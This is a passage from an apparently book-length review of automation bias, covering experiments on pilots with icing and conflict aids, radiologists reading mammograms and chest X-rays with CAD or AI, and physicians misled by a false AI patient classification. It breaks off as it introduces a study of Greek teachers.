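Controllers have shown the same weakness. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers software that warned of conflicts, meaning aircraft on course to pass too close together. Reliable software improved their performance and reduced their mental workload. When the software was imperfect, they were worse at detecting a particular conflict than when they worked without it. The aircraft were on the radar display in both cases, and finding conflicts there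 is the core of a controller's training.

### Wrong advice about ice

The engine-fire studies tested pilots on a single dramatic warning. Experiments on icing were closer to how people use AI, because they tested pilots repeatedly with advice that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

Ice on the wing and ice on the tail can both make an aircraft stall, but they require roughly opposite responses. After a wing stall the pilot lowers the nose and adds power, while after a tail stall the pilot pulls the nose up. The two conditions can be hard to tell apart, and the wrong response makes things worse. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports a survey of regional airline pilots that found gaps and misconceptions in their knowledge of icing. Of the 386 who replied, 93% relied mainly on looking for ice, although the tail isn't always visible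 from the cockpit.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, had 27 commercial pilots each fly 20 simulated approaches. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed what to do. The displays' information was right 70% of the time. The simulator shook the airframe or the controls as real ice would, so the pilots could check the display against physical evidence.

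Bragg and colleagues give the stall rates. Pilots stalled 30% of the time without an aid, about 18% of the time with correct information and about 89% of the time with incorrect information. The wrong advice therefore did far more harm than the right advice did good. If an aid is right with probability p and these rates hold, the expected stall rate is

18.08p + 88.89(1 − p) percent.

This comes to about 39% at the experiment's 70% reliability, so on average the pilots would have been safer without the aid. The aid helps only when it is right more than about 83% of the time. Pilots might follow a more reliable aid even more readily, which would raise the threshold.

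The command display did more damage than the status display when it was wrong, especially in unfamiliar icing conditions. A pilot who sees "ice on tail" still has to choose a response, and may notice while choosing that the shaking doesn't fit, but an instruction lets the pilot skip that step. Bragg and colleagues nevertheless consider commands useful when a pilot must react at once, as in a stall, and prefer status displays when there is time to think or when the wrong action would have very serious consequences.

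McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested the effect of showing pilots the system's confidence. They divided 30 instructor pilots into two groups of 15, and each pilot flew 28 approaches. One group knew only how reliable the system was overall. The other group also saw the system's confidence update during each flight, and had significantly fewer stalls. These pilots also judged the system's accuracy better, and were more likely to reverse their first response when the aircraft did not recover.

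The pilot study compared changing confidence levels with a single figure for overall reliability. Changing levels give a reviewer more information than a constant average, so the result need not conflict with the Wikipedia experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which people checked less when the displayed confidence was high. The display can only help with errors to which the machine assigns lower confidence. When the machine makes a confident error, the display shows high confidence, and the better the display usually works, the more reason a pilot has to follow it.

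These studies show how much wrong advice worsens pilots' performance, but none measures how often pilots reject correct advice (the false override rate). Pilots stalled 18% of the time even with correct information, but some of them may have followed the advice and handled the aircraft badly.

### Ice that the autopilot hid

An autopilot can also mislead a crew while doing exactly what they asked. When ice pushes the nose up, the autopilot pushes it back down and the altitude stays steady. The display looks normal, much as a fluent false paragraph does. If the autopilot disconnects, the crew suddenly has to handle a problem that has been growing for some time.

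In a Delft simulator study, *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (2025), Van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues tested how well pilots notice such hidden problems. Twenty airline pilots flew a model of the Piper Seneca, a light aircraft with two propellers. Each pilot met both a gradual engine failure and a gradual build-up of ice, once while flying by hand and once on autopilot. The researchers mixed in other flights to make the problems harder to recognize, told the pilots that the purpose was to judge the simulator's realism, and asked them to call out anything abnormal.

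| | Engine failure, autopilot | Engine failure, by hand | Icing, autopilot | Icing, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to notice | 20 seconds | 21 seconds | 78 seconds | 70 seconds |
| Most common first cue | Engine pressure gauge (13 of 20) | Aircraft rolling and turning (13 of 20) | Control column moving (12 of 20) | Nose rising, needing repeated correction (20 of 20) |
| Noticed only as the aircraft began to stall | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 |

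Pilots noticed the engine failure, which showed on a gauge, equally fast on autopilot and when flying by hand. Automation seems to have freed some of their attention for the instruments, as its designers intended. The ice did not show on any display. On autopilot, eight of the 20 pilots noticed it only when the aircraft began to stall, compared with two when flying by hand. The difference in average times just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the study is only modest evidence that hand flying helps. The two who noticed late when flying by hand had apparently been correcting the rising nose without realizing it, which hid the problem from them as the autopilot would have.

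Where the pilots put their hands mattered more. In this simulator, the control column moved whenever the autopilot made a correction. Of the 13 pilots who kept their hands on the column during the automated icing flight, 11 noticed the problem before the stall, compared with one of the other seven. The pilots chose where to put their hands, so the more attentive ones may have chosen the column. But feeling the column move is a simple explanation for the difference, and some pilots said their employers already recommend keeping hands near the controls below 10,000 feet. Newer aircraft are moving to controls that stay still when the autopilot acts, which would remove this cue.

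Pilots also found it easier to notice a problem than to diagnose it. Every pilot identified the engine failure, but only six named icing as the plausible cause of the other problem. Others suspected a jammed elevator or shifted cargo. When pilots met the same failure a second time, only two recognized cues from the earlier engine failure, and only one recognized the icing. Pilots evidently don't learn much from one rehearsal when the next case looks different. They probably also notice anomalies sooner in an experiment, where they expect them, than on an ordinary flight.

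### Qantas flight 32

On 4 November 2010, an engine burst on a Qantas Airbus A380 minutes after takeoff from Singapore. Fragments tore through the wing, cutting wires and puncturing fuel tanks. The aircraft's monitoring system showed the crew dozens of messages, each with its own procedure, and the damage had made some of them inappropriate. Several messages concerned a fuel imbalance and called for moving fuel between tanks. The crew had reason to think the wing was leaking and doubted that the transfer system was intact, so they left the fuel where it was.

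The pilots spent about 50 minutes working through the messages and asking which systems they could still rely on. Before landing, they tested how the aircraft handled at low speed. All 469 people on board landed safely in Singapore.

Unlike the pilots in the engine-fire experiment, this crew compared the machine's instructions with what they knew about the aircraft. But they had unusual advantages. Five pilots were in the cockpit, because a check captain was assessing the captain and another was supervising the assessment. The aircraft remained flyable, which gave them time. Most importantly, they had heard a loud bang and knew that something was badly wrong, so they did not have to decide whether to start checking.

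In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, by contrast, the crews could tell that the aircraft was not behaving properly but could not save it. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, attributes both crashes to the crews' inability to overcome the effects of MCAS, software meant to make the new model handle like its predecessor. Acting on a faulty sensor reading, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crews had only minutes to find the cause and counter it, and Boeing had not described MCAS in the manual that the first crew used.

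### From the cockpit to AI

The aviation results that apply best to AI concern the form of the advice. A chatbot that recommends an action resembles the command display, because it lets the user skip the step where they might notice a mismatch. When there is time, an AI system may be safer if it presents its evidence first and leaves the conclusion to the reviewer. The experiments also suggest that a warning in the user manual would do little. The students knew that their computer was fallible, and the pilots had just heard a list of five things to check.

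Pilots usually have more independent evidence to check against than people reviewing AI do. An engine gauge measures the engine regardless of what the autopilot does. If a reviewer asks a chatbot to confirm its own claim, the same model produces both answers and may repeat the error. Aircraft designs sometimes lack this independence too, as when a single faulty sensor set off MCAS.

Cockpit automation is also much narrower than a language model. Engineers can list the signs of an engine fire other than the alarm, and an instructor can rehearse them, but no one can list the signs of every false statement a language model might produce. An aircraft type stays in service for decades, so a lesson about its autopilot remains useful for most of a career, while a lesson about one AI model may be out of date within a year.

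Kahn and colleagues examine automation bias at three levels: the user, the technical design and the organization. Aviation addresses all three, through training, cockpit displays and incident reporting. An office that sends its staff on an AI course but has no way to collect the errors they find has adopted only part of aviation's approach.

Reviewers on the ground have far more time than pilots. A pilot may have seconds to judge a warning, whereas a police officer can take an hour over a report. The simulator results may therefore understate how well people catch errors in office work. But when a pilot responds wrongly, the aircraft soon shakes, sinks or stalls, and McGuirl and Sarter's pilots used those signs to change their minds. A false sentence in a report produces no such signal and can remain until someone checks it.

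## Radiologists reading with AI

A missed cancer on a scan, like a false sentence in a report, gives no immediate sign of error, and the mistake may take years to surface. Radiologists always have independent evidence to check an AI's opinion against, because they can see the scan themselves, but they often don't find out promptly who was right. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), by five radiology societies, describes the hope that radiologists and AI would catch each other's errors, and notes that recent studies call it into question.

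### How radiologists find out that they were wrong

Most of the evidence comes from breast screening, in which healthy women have mammograms (breast X-rays) at regular intervals, every three years in Britain. The reader either clears the woman or recalls her for more tests. Further imaging or a biopsy usually shows within weeks whether a recalled woman has cancer, but the reader learns that a clearance was mistaken only if a cancer turns up later. Doctors call a cancer that appears between screening rounds an interval cancer, and a panel may review the earlier mammogram to decide whether the reader should have seen it.

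When an AI also examines the mammogram, the feedback on its errors depends on what the radiologist does:

| AI output | Radiologist's decision | What the radiologist can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Marks an area | Recall | Within weeks, whether the mark was right |
| Marks an area | Clear | Nothing, unless a cancer appears later |
| No mark | Recall | Within weeks, whether the AI missed a cancer |
| No mark | Clear | Nothing, unless a cancer appears later |

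Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 mammograms a year, 8 women in 1,000 have cancer, and the AI fails to mark one cancer in ten. The AI then misses four of the 40 cancers in that year's mammograms. If the radiologist catches two of them, biopsies soon confirm those two. The other two may not be discovered until years later.

Many screening programs have two people read every mammogram, which gives each of them a quick second opinion. But a second opinion doesn't confirm whether the patient has cancer, and if both readers have seen the same AI output, they may share its error. Readers can also practice on test sets of old mammograms with known outcomes, which give immediate feedback but contain far more cancers than ordinary work. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) cites a study in which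 readers' accuracy on a test set correlated only weakly with their accuracy in the clinic.

Feedback is scarcer still for chest X-rays. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that most chest conditions have no definitive test, and that where one exists, whether doctors order it depends on what the radiologist recommended. Only imaging, surgery or an autopsy can confirm an enlarged heart, for example. A radiologist can therefore read chest X-rays for decades without learning how many of their readings were correct.

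### Cancers that the software left unmarked

Radiologists worked with fallible software long before modern AI. Older programs, known as computer-aided detection (CAD), marked areas of a mammogram that might deserve a closer look and left the judgment to the radiologist. In an early evaluation, a CAD program called R2 ImageChecker marked about 90% of cancers, but it also averaged two marks per case.

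In a British trial, 50 readers examined 180 cases with and without this program, and on average it made no significant difference. The trial contained too few program failures to show how they affected readers, so Alberdi and colleagues assembled 60 new cases, including 30 cancers. The program had missed 20 of the cancers, leaving nine unmarked and marking the other 11 only in the wrong place.

Twenty readers examined the cases with the program's marks and recalled only 52% of the cancers. The researchers then gave the same cases without the marks to 19 other readers, to find out whether the program had misled the first group or the cancers were unusually hard to see.

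| Type of cancer | Recalled by readers with CAD | Recalled by readers without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Marked correctly (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Unmarked (9) | 21% | 46% |

Both explanations were partly right. The cancers were hard to detect, since even readers without CAD missed many of them, but readers with CAD did much worse on those it left unmarked. The two groups were different people, and the researchers could not assign them at random because they planned the second study only after seeing the first result. Six senior readers later examined the cancers knowing the answers, and from their ratings the researchers judged that six cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. When those six were excluded, readers with CAD recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers and readers without it recalled 54%. The gap remained, but only five unmarked cancers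 were left in the comparison.

Some readers didn't notice that the program was failing. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the earlier trial, and five found its marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

Alberdi and colleagues offer two explanations for the missed cancers. Readers may have searched less carefully when they saw no mark, or they may have noticed something ambiguous and decided it was harmless because the program had not marked it. In the second case, readers would have been using the program for diagnosis, although its designers meant it only to help with detection.

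The original trial's average result also hid differences between readers. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini, 2013), a later analysis, found that CAD helped less able readers with the easier cancers and hindered the most able readers with the difficult ones. American clinics adopted CAD on a large scale anyway. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the Milan breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane writes that later studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to find the expected benefit. He partly blames how radiologists read alongside CAD.

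### Why missed cancers and false alarms affect readers differently

Modern AI is more accurate than CAD, but its misses have a similar effect. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten readers from Britain's public screening program, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 mammograms unaided, then examined them again six weeks later with a commercial AI that marked every area it gave a suspicion score of 10 or more out of 100. The cases the researchers chose included 14 cancers the AI missed and 14 false alarms in healthy women.

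For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. For healthy women whom the AI wrongly flagged, the readers' median specificity (the share they correctly cleared) rose from 21% unaided to 39% with AI.

*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) concludes that radiologists' skepticism toward the AI's marks is reasonably well calibrated, but this second result is less reassuring than it looks. Readers using the AI caught about 39% of its false alarms, the same share as of the cancers it missed, and wrongly recalled the other 61% or so of the healthy women it had flagged. The two kinds of error differ when aided reading is compared with unaided reading. Without the AI, readers would have recalled 79% of those healthy women, so their mammograms were evidently hard for radiologists as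 well as for the AI.

Readers recalled fewer women when they used AI, both among those whose cancers it had missed and among the healthy women it had flagged. A missing mark would understandably discourage a recall, but it is less clear why a false alarm would.

One possible reason is that many of the false alarms were mild. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces a healthy woman's mammogram on which the AI had marked three areas, scoring two of them at 35 out of 100 and one at 10. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked something on it when reading alone, but only two did so with the AI. A reader who was already worried about an area may have found a score of 35 reassuring. If so, the readers improved by following the AI's low score, which was closer to the truth than their own suspicion, rather than by catching its error.

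Ordinary experience would also teach readers to discount the AI's marks and trust unmarked mammograms. Suppose an AI marks 90% of cancers and 40% of healthy women's mammograms. Among 1,000 women, eight of whom have cancer, it marks about seven cancers and 397 healthy women, so only one marked mammogram in 56 contains a cancer. Of the roughly 596 mammograms it leaves unmarked, about one in 750 contains a cancer. Readers who learn to treat an unmarked mammogram as probably normal are correct, but this lesson fails them on the rare occasions when the AI has missed a cancer and only they can still catch it.

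The test set deliberately included many cancers that the AI missed. Of the 20 cases that the AI in effect called normal, 14 contained cancer. The result therefore indicates how readers behave when the AI misses a cancer, but gives little indication of how many cancers a screening program would miss. The study was also a small pilot with one company's software, and the readers had little experience with AI. Everyone read the cases unaided first, so some of the change could come from seeing them a second time, although that would not readily explain why the readers got worse at finding cancer.

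The eye-tracking data give some support to the idea that readers searched less. On cancers the AI had missed, their eyes fixed on 0.44 points per second, compared with 0.47 when they read alone. On false alarms, each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Taib and colleagues interpret the first difference as reduced search and the second as a quicker, more superficial review. But a 6% drop in the rate of fixations seems small beside a fall in sensitivity of 32 percentage points. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and dismissed it, which was the second explanation that Alberdi and colleagues proposed for CAD.

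Correct AI marks, however, can usefully direct a radiologist's attention. Hall (2025) describes an eye-tracking study of 12 radiologists and 150 mammograms. Those using AI looked longer at areas containing lesions and were slightly better at telling cancers from normal cases. This effect on attention may hurt performance when the AI fails to mark a lesion.

### Wrong suggestions and years of experience

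Some systems suggest a diagnosis as well as a place to look. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, a standard set of categories that guides what doctors do next. The researchers made up an AI system that the radiologists believed was real, and showed its suggested category with each mammogram. They gave the right category for the first ten mammograms, to establish trust, and the wrong one for 12 of the remaining 40.

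The radiologists' accuracy depended heavily on whether the AI's suggestion was right. Because the experiment measured accuracy in both cases, we can apply the first section's condition that review reduces errors only if the machine is wrong often enough. The last column below is calculated from the results of Dratsch and colleagues.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | AI error rate above which their review would help |
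|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 51% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 43% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28% |

The very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in practice according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, corrected more than twice as many wrong AI suggestions as the beginners. They also disagreed with about 18% of the right ones. At those rates, their review would improve accuracy only if more than 28% of the AI's ratings were wrong. The beginners' review would help only if more than half were wrong.

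These thresholds are probably too pessimistic. The experiment counted a rating as wrong if it was off by a single category, even though some neighboring categories lead to the same care. Radiologists might also behave differently with a system they knew to be better or worse. And because every mammogram came with a suggestion, the figures don't show how accurate the radiologists would have been alone. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were hard to read, the radiologists would have made some of the errors anyway.

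In this experiment, unlike the eye-tracking study, false alarms could mislead readers badly. When the suggested category was too high, beginners followed it significantly more than moderately or very experienced readers did, averaging 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias, compared with 2.4 and 1.2. Taib's readers were veterans and saw numerical scores, whereas these beginners saw a definite category. Experience and a milder presentation by the AI may therefore both help readers resist false alarms.

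### Heatmaps and reading first

An AI's suggested category might be easier to question if it came with an explanation. One common kind is a heatmap, which colors the parts of the image that most influenced the AI's output. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which Pesapane's group had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: first without AI, then with its suggested category, and finally with the category and a heatmap. The researchers had secretly moved 30% of the AI's suggestions by one category, which made them wrong but plausible.

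| | Category only | Category and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| AI shown before the radiologist decided | 36.1% followed (65 of 180) | 17.8% (32 of 180) |
| AI shown after a first reading | 33.9% changed a correct reading (61 of 180) | 17.2% (31 of 180) |

Heatmaps appear to have halved the influence of wrong advice, but there are two reasons to be careful about this result. The heatmap phase seems to have come last for everyone, so the radiologists had already read the same mammograms twice. The alterations may also have made the heatmaps unusually revealing. If the researchers changed the AI's category but not its heatmap, the two would sometimes have conflicted, and a reader could have noticed, for example, a worrying category beside a heatmap with nothing worrying in it. When a real AI makes a mistake, its category and heatmap come from the same faulty analysis and will often agree.

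An earlier experiment found much less benefit. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) varied how much explanation radiologists received, and separately tried to influence their attitude to AI beforehand. Neither did much to stop the radiologists from following wrong suggestions. Pesapane himself warns that a heatmap shows where the AI found something but not why, and that it can make a wrong assessment more convincing. He recommends using the heatmap as a reason to look again.

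He also advises radiologists to form their own reading before they open the AI's, calling this the easiest available protection against anchoring on someone else's answer. His group's results lend this little support, since radiologists who had already reached a correct reading abandoned it almost as often as the others followed the AI from the start. But reading first also leaves a useful record of what the radiologist thought before seeing the AI's answer. Pesapane suggests writing one line about every disagreement with the AI. After a year, a department that also tracked outcomes would know where the system tends to fail on the department's own patients, which ordinary practice rarely reveals.

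The least experienced radiologists in the experiment followed wrong advice in 41.7% of AI-first cases, and the most experienced in 30.0%. The six radiologists were split into three groups of two, and each group had 60 such cases, so the difference is 25 decisions against 18. Two other juniors might have done as well as the seniors. The percentages also don't estimate what happens in screening, because half the cases in the set were malignant and its error rate was far above what a hospital would accept.

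### When radiologists give AI too little weight

An experiment by Agarwal and colleagues suggests that radiologists trust AI too little, whereas the mammography studies suggest they trust it too much. The researchers recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays with and without predictions from CheXpert, an AI that estimates the probability of various conditions from the image alone. In some cases the radiologists also received the patient's clinical history. Before starting, the radiologists saw figures on the AI's accuracy and 50 examples of its output. Since definitive tests rarely exist, the researchers used the average judgment of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer.

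By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet its predictions did not improve their average performance. The radiologists did take the predictions into account, since their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's. They did better when the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, but worse when its prediction was uncertain. Clinical history, by contrast, brought their estimates 4% closer to the correct answer.

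To explain this, the researchers estimated how radiologists combine the AI's evidence with their own. In simplified form, their result is

final odds = (own odds)^0.88 × (AI evidence)^0.26.

Odds are the probability of having the condition divided by the probability of not having it. The AI evidence is how many times as often the AI gives that output for patients with the condition as for patients without it. If the AI's evidence were independent of the radiologist's, both exponents should be 1. An exponent of 0.26 means radiologists heavily discount the AI, while counting their own opinion almost in full.

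In the formula, radiologists also make a second mistake by treating the AI's evidence as independent of their own, even though both come from the same X-ray. A radiologist might think a condition has a 20% chance of being present, then see an AI output that is nine times as common in patients who have it as in patients who don't. If the AI has detected something the radiologist overlooked, the probability should rise to 69%. If it has only reacted to a shadow the radiologist already considered, the probability should stay at 20%. The formula gives 34% in both cases, which is much too low in the first and too high in the second.

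Ignoring the overlap can even push a radiologist in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, the radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance at 60%, and the AI estimates 30%. The AI's estimate is based on the same shadow, so its lower number should make the radiologist less sure. A radiologist who ignores the overlap may instead become more sure, because 30% is well above the usual 10%. Agarwal and colleagues found that ignoring the overlap would move radiologists' estimates in the wrong direction in about 23% of assessments, and radiologists were in fact less accurate in those cases when they had the AI.

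The two mistakes have different effects. A radiologist who only underweighted the AI would still benefit from it, though less than possible, because each adjustment would be too small but in the right direction. In the researchers' model, neglect of the overlap is needed to explain why radiologists got worse when the AI was unsure. Teaching them to give AI more weight without teaching them about the overlap could therefore do harm.

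Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. This resembles the division of labor that worked best in the Wikipedia experiment. But their conclusion depends on the AI's confidence being informative, and on using radiologists' opinions as the standard of truth. If five experts and the AI all misread the same kind of shadow, the AI's answer would count as correct.

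### How both findings can be true

Radiologists can follow too much wrong advice from an AI and still give it too little weight overall. Studies that plant errors usually report what happens when the AI is wrong. But even a reader who gave the AI the right weight would sometimes follow it into error, because some wrong outputs look the same as right ones at the time. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the very experienced readers failed to correct more than half of the wrong suggestions and disagreed with nearly a fifth of the right ones.

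Radiologists may also rely on the AI too much while searching an image and too little while judging how likely a condition is. In screening, a reader has to search the whole image for something that usually isn't there, and a missing AI mark can make that search less thorough before the reader has formed an opinion. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists had to give a probability for each condition, so they considered the conditions one by one. By the time they weighed the AI's figure, they had their own opinion to defend. This explanation fits the results, but a proper test would have the same people do both tasks.

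General advice to trust AI more, or less, would then fix one problem and worsen the other. More specific habits might avoid this. For example, a reader could search every unmarked mammogram as thoroughly as usual and, when the AI's assessment of a visible finding differs from their own, check whether the AI has detected anything new.

How serious each mistake is depends on the AI. CheXpert was better than most of the radiologists who used it, so discounting it was a serious mistake. General-purpose chatbots are weaker at this work, so discounting their readings does less harm. In a 2026 test of 16 AI models on 200 cases, with penalties for confident errors, radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000 points and the best model scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*.

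### Whether experience predicts who benefits

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) examined which of 140 radiologists from the chest X-ray experiment the AI helped. The effect varied widely, but it was not reliably predicted by years of experience, specialization in chest imaging, previous use of AI or skill at reading without AI. Radiologists who were better on their own generally remained better with AI.

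The size of the AI's errors mattered more. When its probability was within 20 percentage points of the correct one, it improved radiologists' estimates by an average of 0.7 points. When it was off by more than 80 points, it made their estimates about 17 points worse. Errors that large affected only 371 assessments, compared with about 176,000 in the accurate group, but they are the closest thing in the data to confident errors. Yu and colleagues conclude that radiologists struggle to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones.

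AI overestimates did more harm than underestimates of the same size, the reverse of the pattern in the mammography eye-tracking study. Most of the conditions were absent in most patients, so radiologists may already have tended to estimate too high, and a low figure from the AI would then have corrected them. Yu and colleagues caution against inferring how radiologists think from this pattern, because the true probability, the radiologist's opinion and the AI's error are hard to separate. At the least, the result shows that missed findings are not always worse than false alarms for radiologists.

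The finding about experience may not conflict with that of Dratsch and colleagues, whose veterans resisted wrong suggestions much better than beginners did, because the two studies measured different things. The total effect of an AI includes what people gain from its correct output as well as what they lose to its errors. Veterans may lose less because they catch more errors, but also gain less because they already knew most of what the AI could tell them. These differences could roughly cancel out.

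*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* (2025), a study from Singapore, is consistent with the second half of that explanation. AI raised the share of cancers that junior residents detected from 56.9% to 61.6%, and the share that senior residents detected from 55.4% to 64.1%. The consultants' share rose from 68.5% to 70.5%, which could be due to chance.

Yu and colleagues also identify a statistical problem with comparing weak and strong readers. A reader who scores badly on a set of cases partly through bad luck will probably score better on the same cases next time, with or without AI. Weaker radiologists seemed to benefit more from AI when the researchers measured skill and improvement on the same cases, but the relationship was no longer significant when they used separate cases. The Singapore study grouped people by rank, not test scores, so this problem doesn't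 explain its result, but it may explain some earlier claims that AI helps the weakest readers most.

Radiologists with more accurate beliefs about their own performance seem to gain more from AI, according to a 2026 analysis cited by Agarwal and colleagues. They know when their own impression is weak and the AI's deserves more weight. Radiologists get too little feedback in everyday practice to learn this, but they can learn it in an afternoon from a test set that reports how often they were right at each level of confidence.

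## Doctors and teachers shown evidence that the AI was wrong

Radiologists can see their mistakes within an afternoon by using a test set, but this helps only if professionals learn from such evidence. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas and colleagues gave physicians a false AI classification of patients, then showed them the outcome of every treatment decision. The physicians could have discovered the error by counting recoveries, but on average they kept believing the AI.

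### Sixty patients and a meaningless label

The first experiment involved 105 physicians with an average of 13 years' experience. They imagined treating an invented disease with an unproven drug. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of their 60 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician saw the label, chose whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the labels did not predict how well the drug worked.

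The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients but only 56% of the others. A typical physician therefore left about 13 "less sensitive" patients untreated, and treating them would have cured about seven more. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100 for each group. The researchers counted 50 as correct, because the drug raised the recovery rate by 50 percentage points. The average ratings were 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

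In the second experiment, 118 other physicians rated a drug that had no effect. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with or without it, so the correct rating was zero. The average ratings were 67.6 and 47.2, almost the same as when the drug worked.

Unlike the researchers, some physicians may have taken "effectiveness" to mean the percentage of treated patients who recovered, which was 70. In both experiments, the rating for "highly sensitive" patients was close to 70, so it would have been right on that reading. This weakens the claim that physicians badly overrated the useless drug, but it doesn't explain the effect of the label. The two groups should have received the same rating on either reading, but physicians rated them about 20 points apart.

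### How the label biased the evidence

To find out whether a drug works, a physician has to compare patients who took it with patients who didn't. The label influenced whom the physicians treated, and therefore what they could compare. The counts below are calculated for a physician who treated each group at the average rate.

| | Working drug, "highly sensitive" | Working drug, "less sensitive" | Useless drug, "highly sensitive" | Useless drug, "less sensitive" |
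|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated patients | 27 | 17 | 23 | 11 |
| Treated patients who recovered | 19 | 12 | 16 | 8 |
| Untreated patients | 3 | 13 | 7 | 19 |
| Untreated patients who recovered | 1 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| Average effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51 | 67.6 | 47.2 |

With the working drug, the physician saw only about three untreated patients in the "highly sensitive" group, too few to show how many would have recovered anyway. With the useless drug, 16 "highly sensitive" patients recovered after taking it, compared with eight of the others. When treatment and recovery often occur together, people tend to credit the treatment even if patients recover just as often without it, which psychologists call a causal illusion. Physicians who follow the label treat more patients in the "highly sensitive" group and so see more recoveries after treatment there, which makes the drug seem to work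 better for that group, as the AI predicted.

Differences between physicians are consistent with this account. Physicians who gave the drug to more of the "less sensitive" patients also rated it as more effective for those patients, with a correlation of 0.40 in the first experiment and 0.57 in the second. But causation could run the other way, since physicians who believe a drug works will prescribe it more.

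Biased evidence can't be the whole explanation. With the useless drug, a typical physician saw 11 treated and 19 untreated "less sensitive" patients, and about 70% of each group recovered. That comparison was reasonable, but the average rating was still 47.2.

The physicians had a better reason to keep believing the label. With 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, the recovery rates could easily differ by 10 or 15 percentage points by chance. The AI never specified how much more sensitive the first group was, so a physician who trusted it could reasonably have still believed in a small difference after seeing all 60 patients.

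### The same task with lay people

The team had already given this task to people without medical training. In *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025) gave 99 internet users a version in which the drug worked and 170 psychology students a version in which it didn't. They presented the classification without mentioning AI. Some participants had a tight budget for drugs and others an ample one, but even the tight budget was enough to treat all 60 patients.

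The internet users with a tight budget mostly saved the drug for the "highly sensitive" patients. Those with an ample budget treated both groups at similar rates, so their evidence was nearly balanced, but they still rated the drug as significantly more effective for the "highly sensitive" patients. The label evidently influenced their judgment directly, as well as through the evidence they collected. So persuading physicians to treat both groups alike might not be enough. They might also need to record and count the outcomes.

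Like the lay people, the physicians kept following a label that the outcomes contradicted. But the comparison doesn't show that the word "AI" made the physicians more trusting, because the lay people made the same mistake without it. No group of physicians saw correct labels or labels attributed to a human expert. Neither the physicians' general attitudes to AI nor their opinion of this system's reliability predicted how often they followed the label. After seeing all the outcomes, they rated its reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average.

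### Medical training and the habit of deferring

Vinas and colleagues suggest that medical training may discourage doctors from challenging a classification. Most physicians learn to follow established guidelines unless they have a strong reason not to. This is usually sensible, since a guideline draws on far more cases than one doctor will see. Physicians trained in clinical research might be more willing to treat the AI's label as a hypothesis and test it against their patients' recoveries.

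The experiments did not test this idea, because participants were chosen for being doctors, not for their research experience. It is plausible because research training teaches people to compare treated with untreated patients, and the physicians in the useless-drug experiment seem to have neglected that comparison. It is less certain that researchers would remember to make it in a busy clinic.

The task also kept physicians from using most of what they know, because the disease was invented and the patients had no medical history or test results. In a real clinic, a doctor might notice that a "less sensitive" patient had responded well to a similar drug. The researchers accept that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable given this lack of knowledge, but they argue that the physicians' ratings should still have reflected the recoveries. Doctors at work usually have relevant knowledge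 and much poorer feedback than the task provided, so the results are a poor guide to how often they catch AI errors. The results do suggest that quick feedback is not enough to make professionals notice a false classification.

### Greek teachers and a wrong mark

Teachers usually get one-sided feedback on their marking, because pupils may complain about a mark that is too low but have little reason to complain about one that is too high. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed evidence of both kinds of error to 1,339 Greek teachers, who had taught for an average of 20 years.

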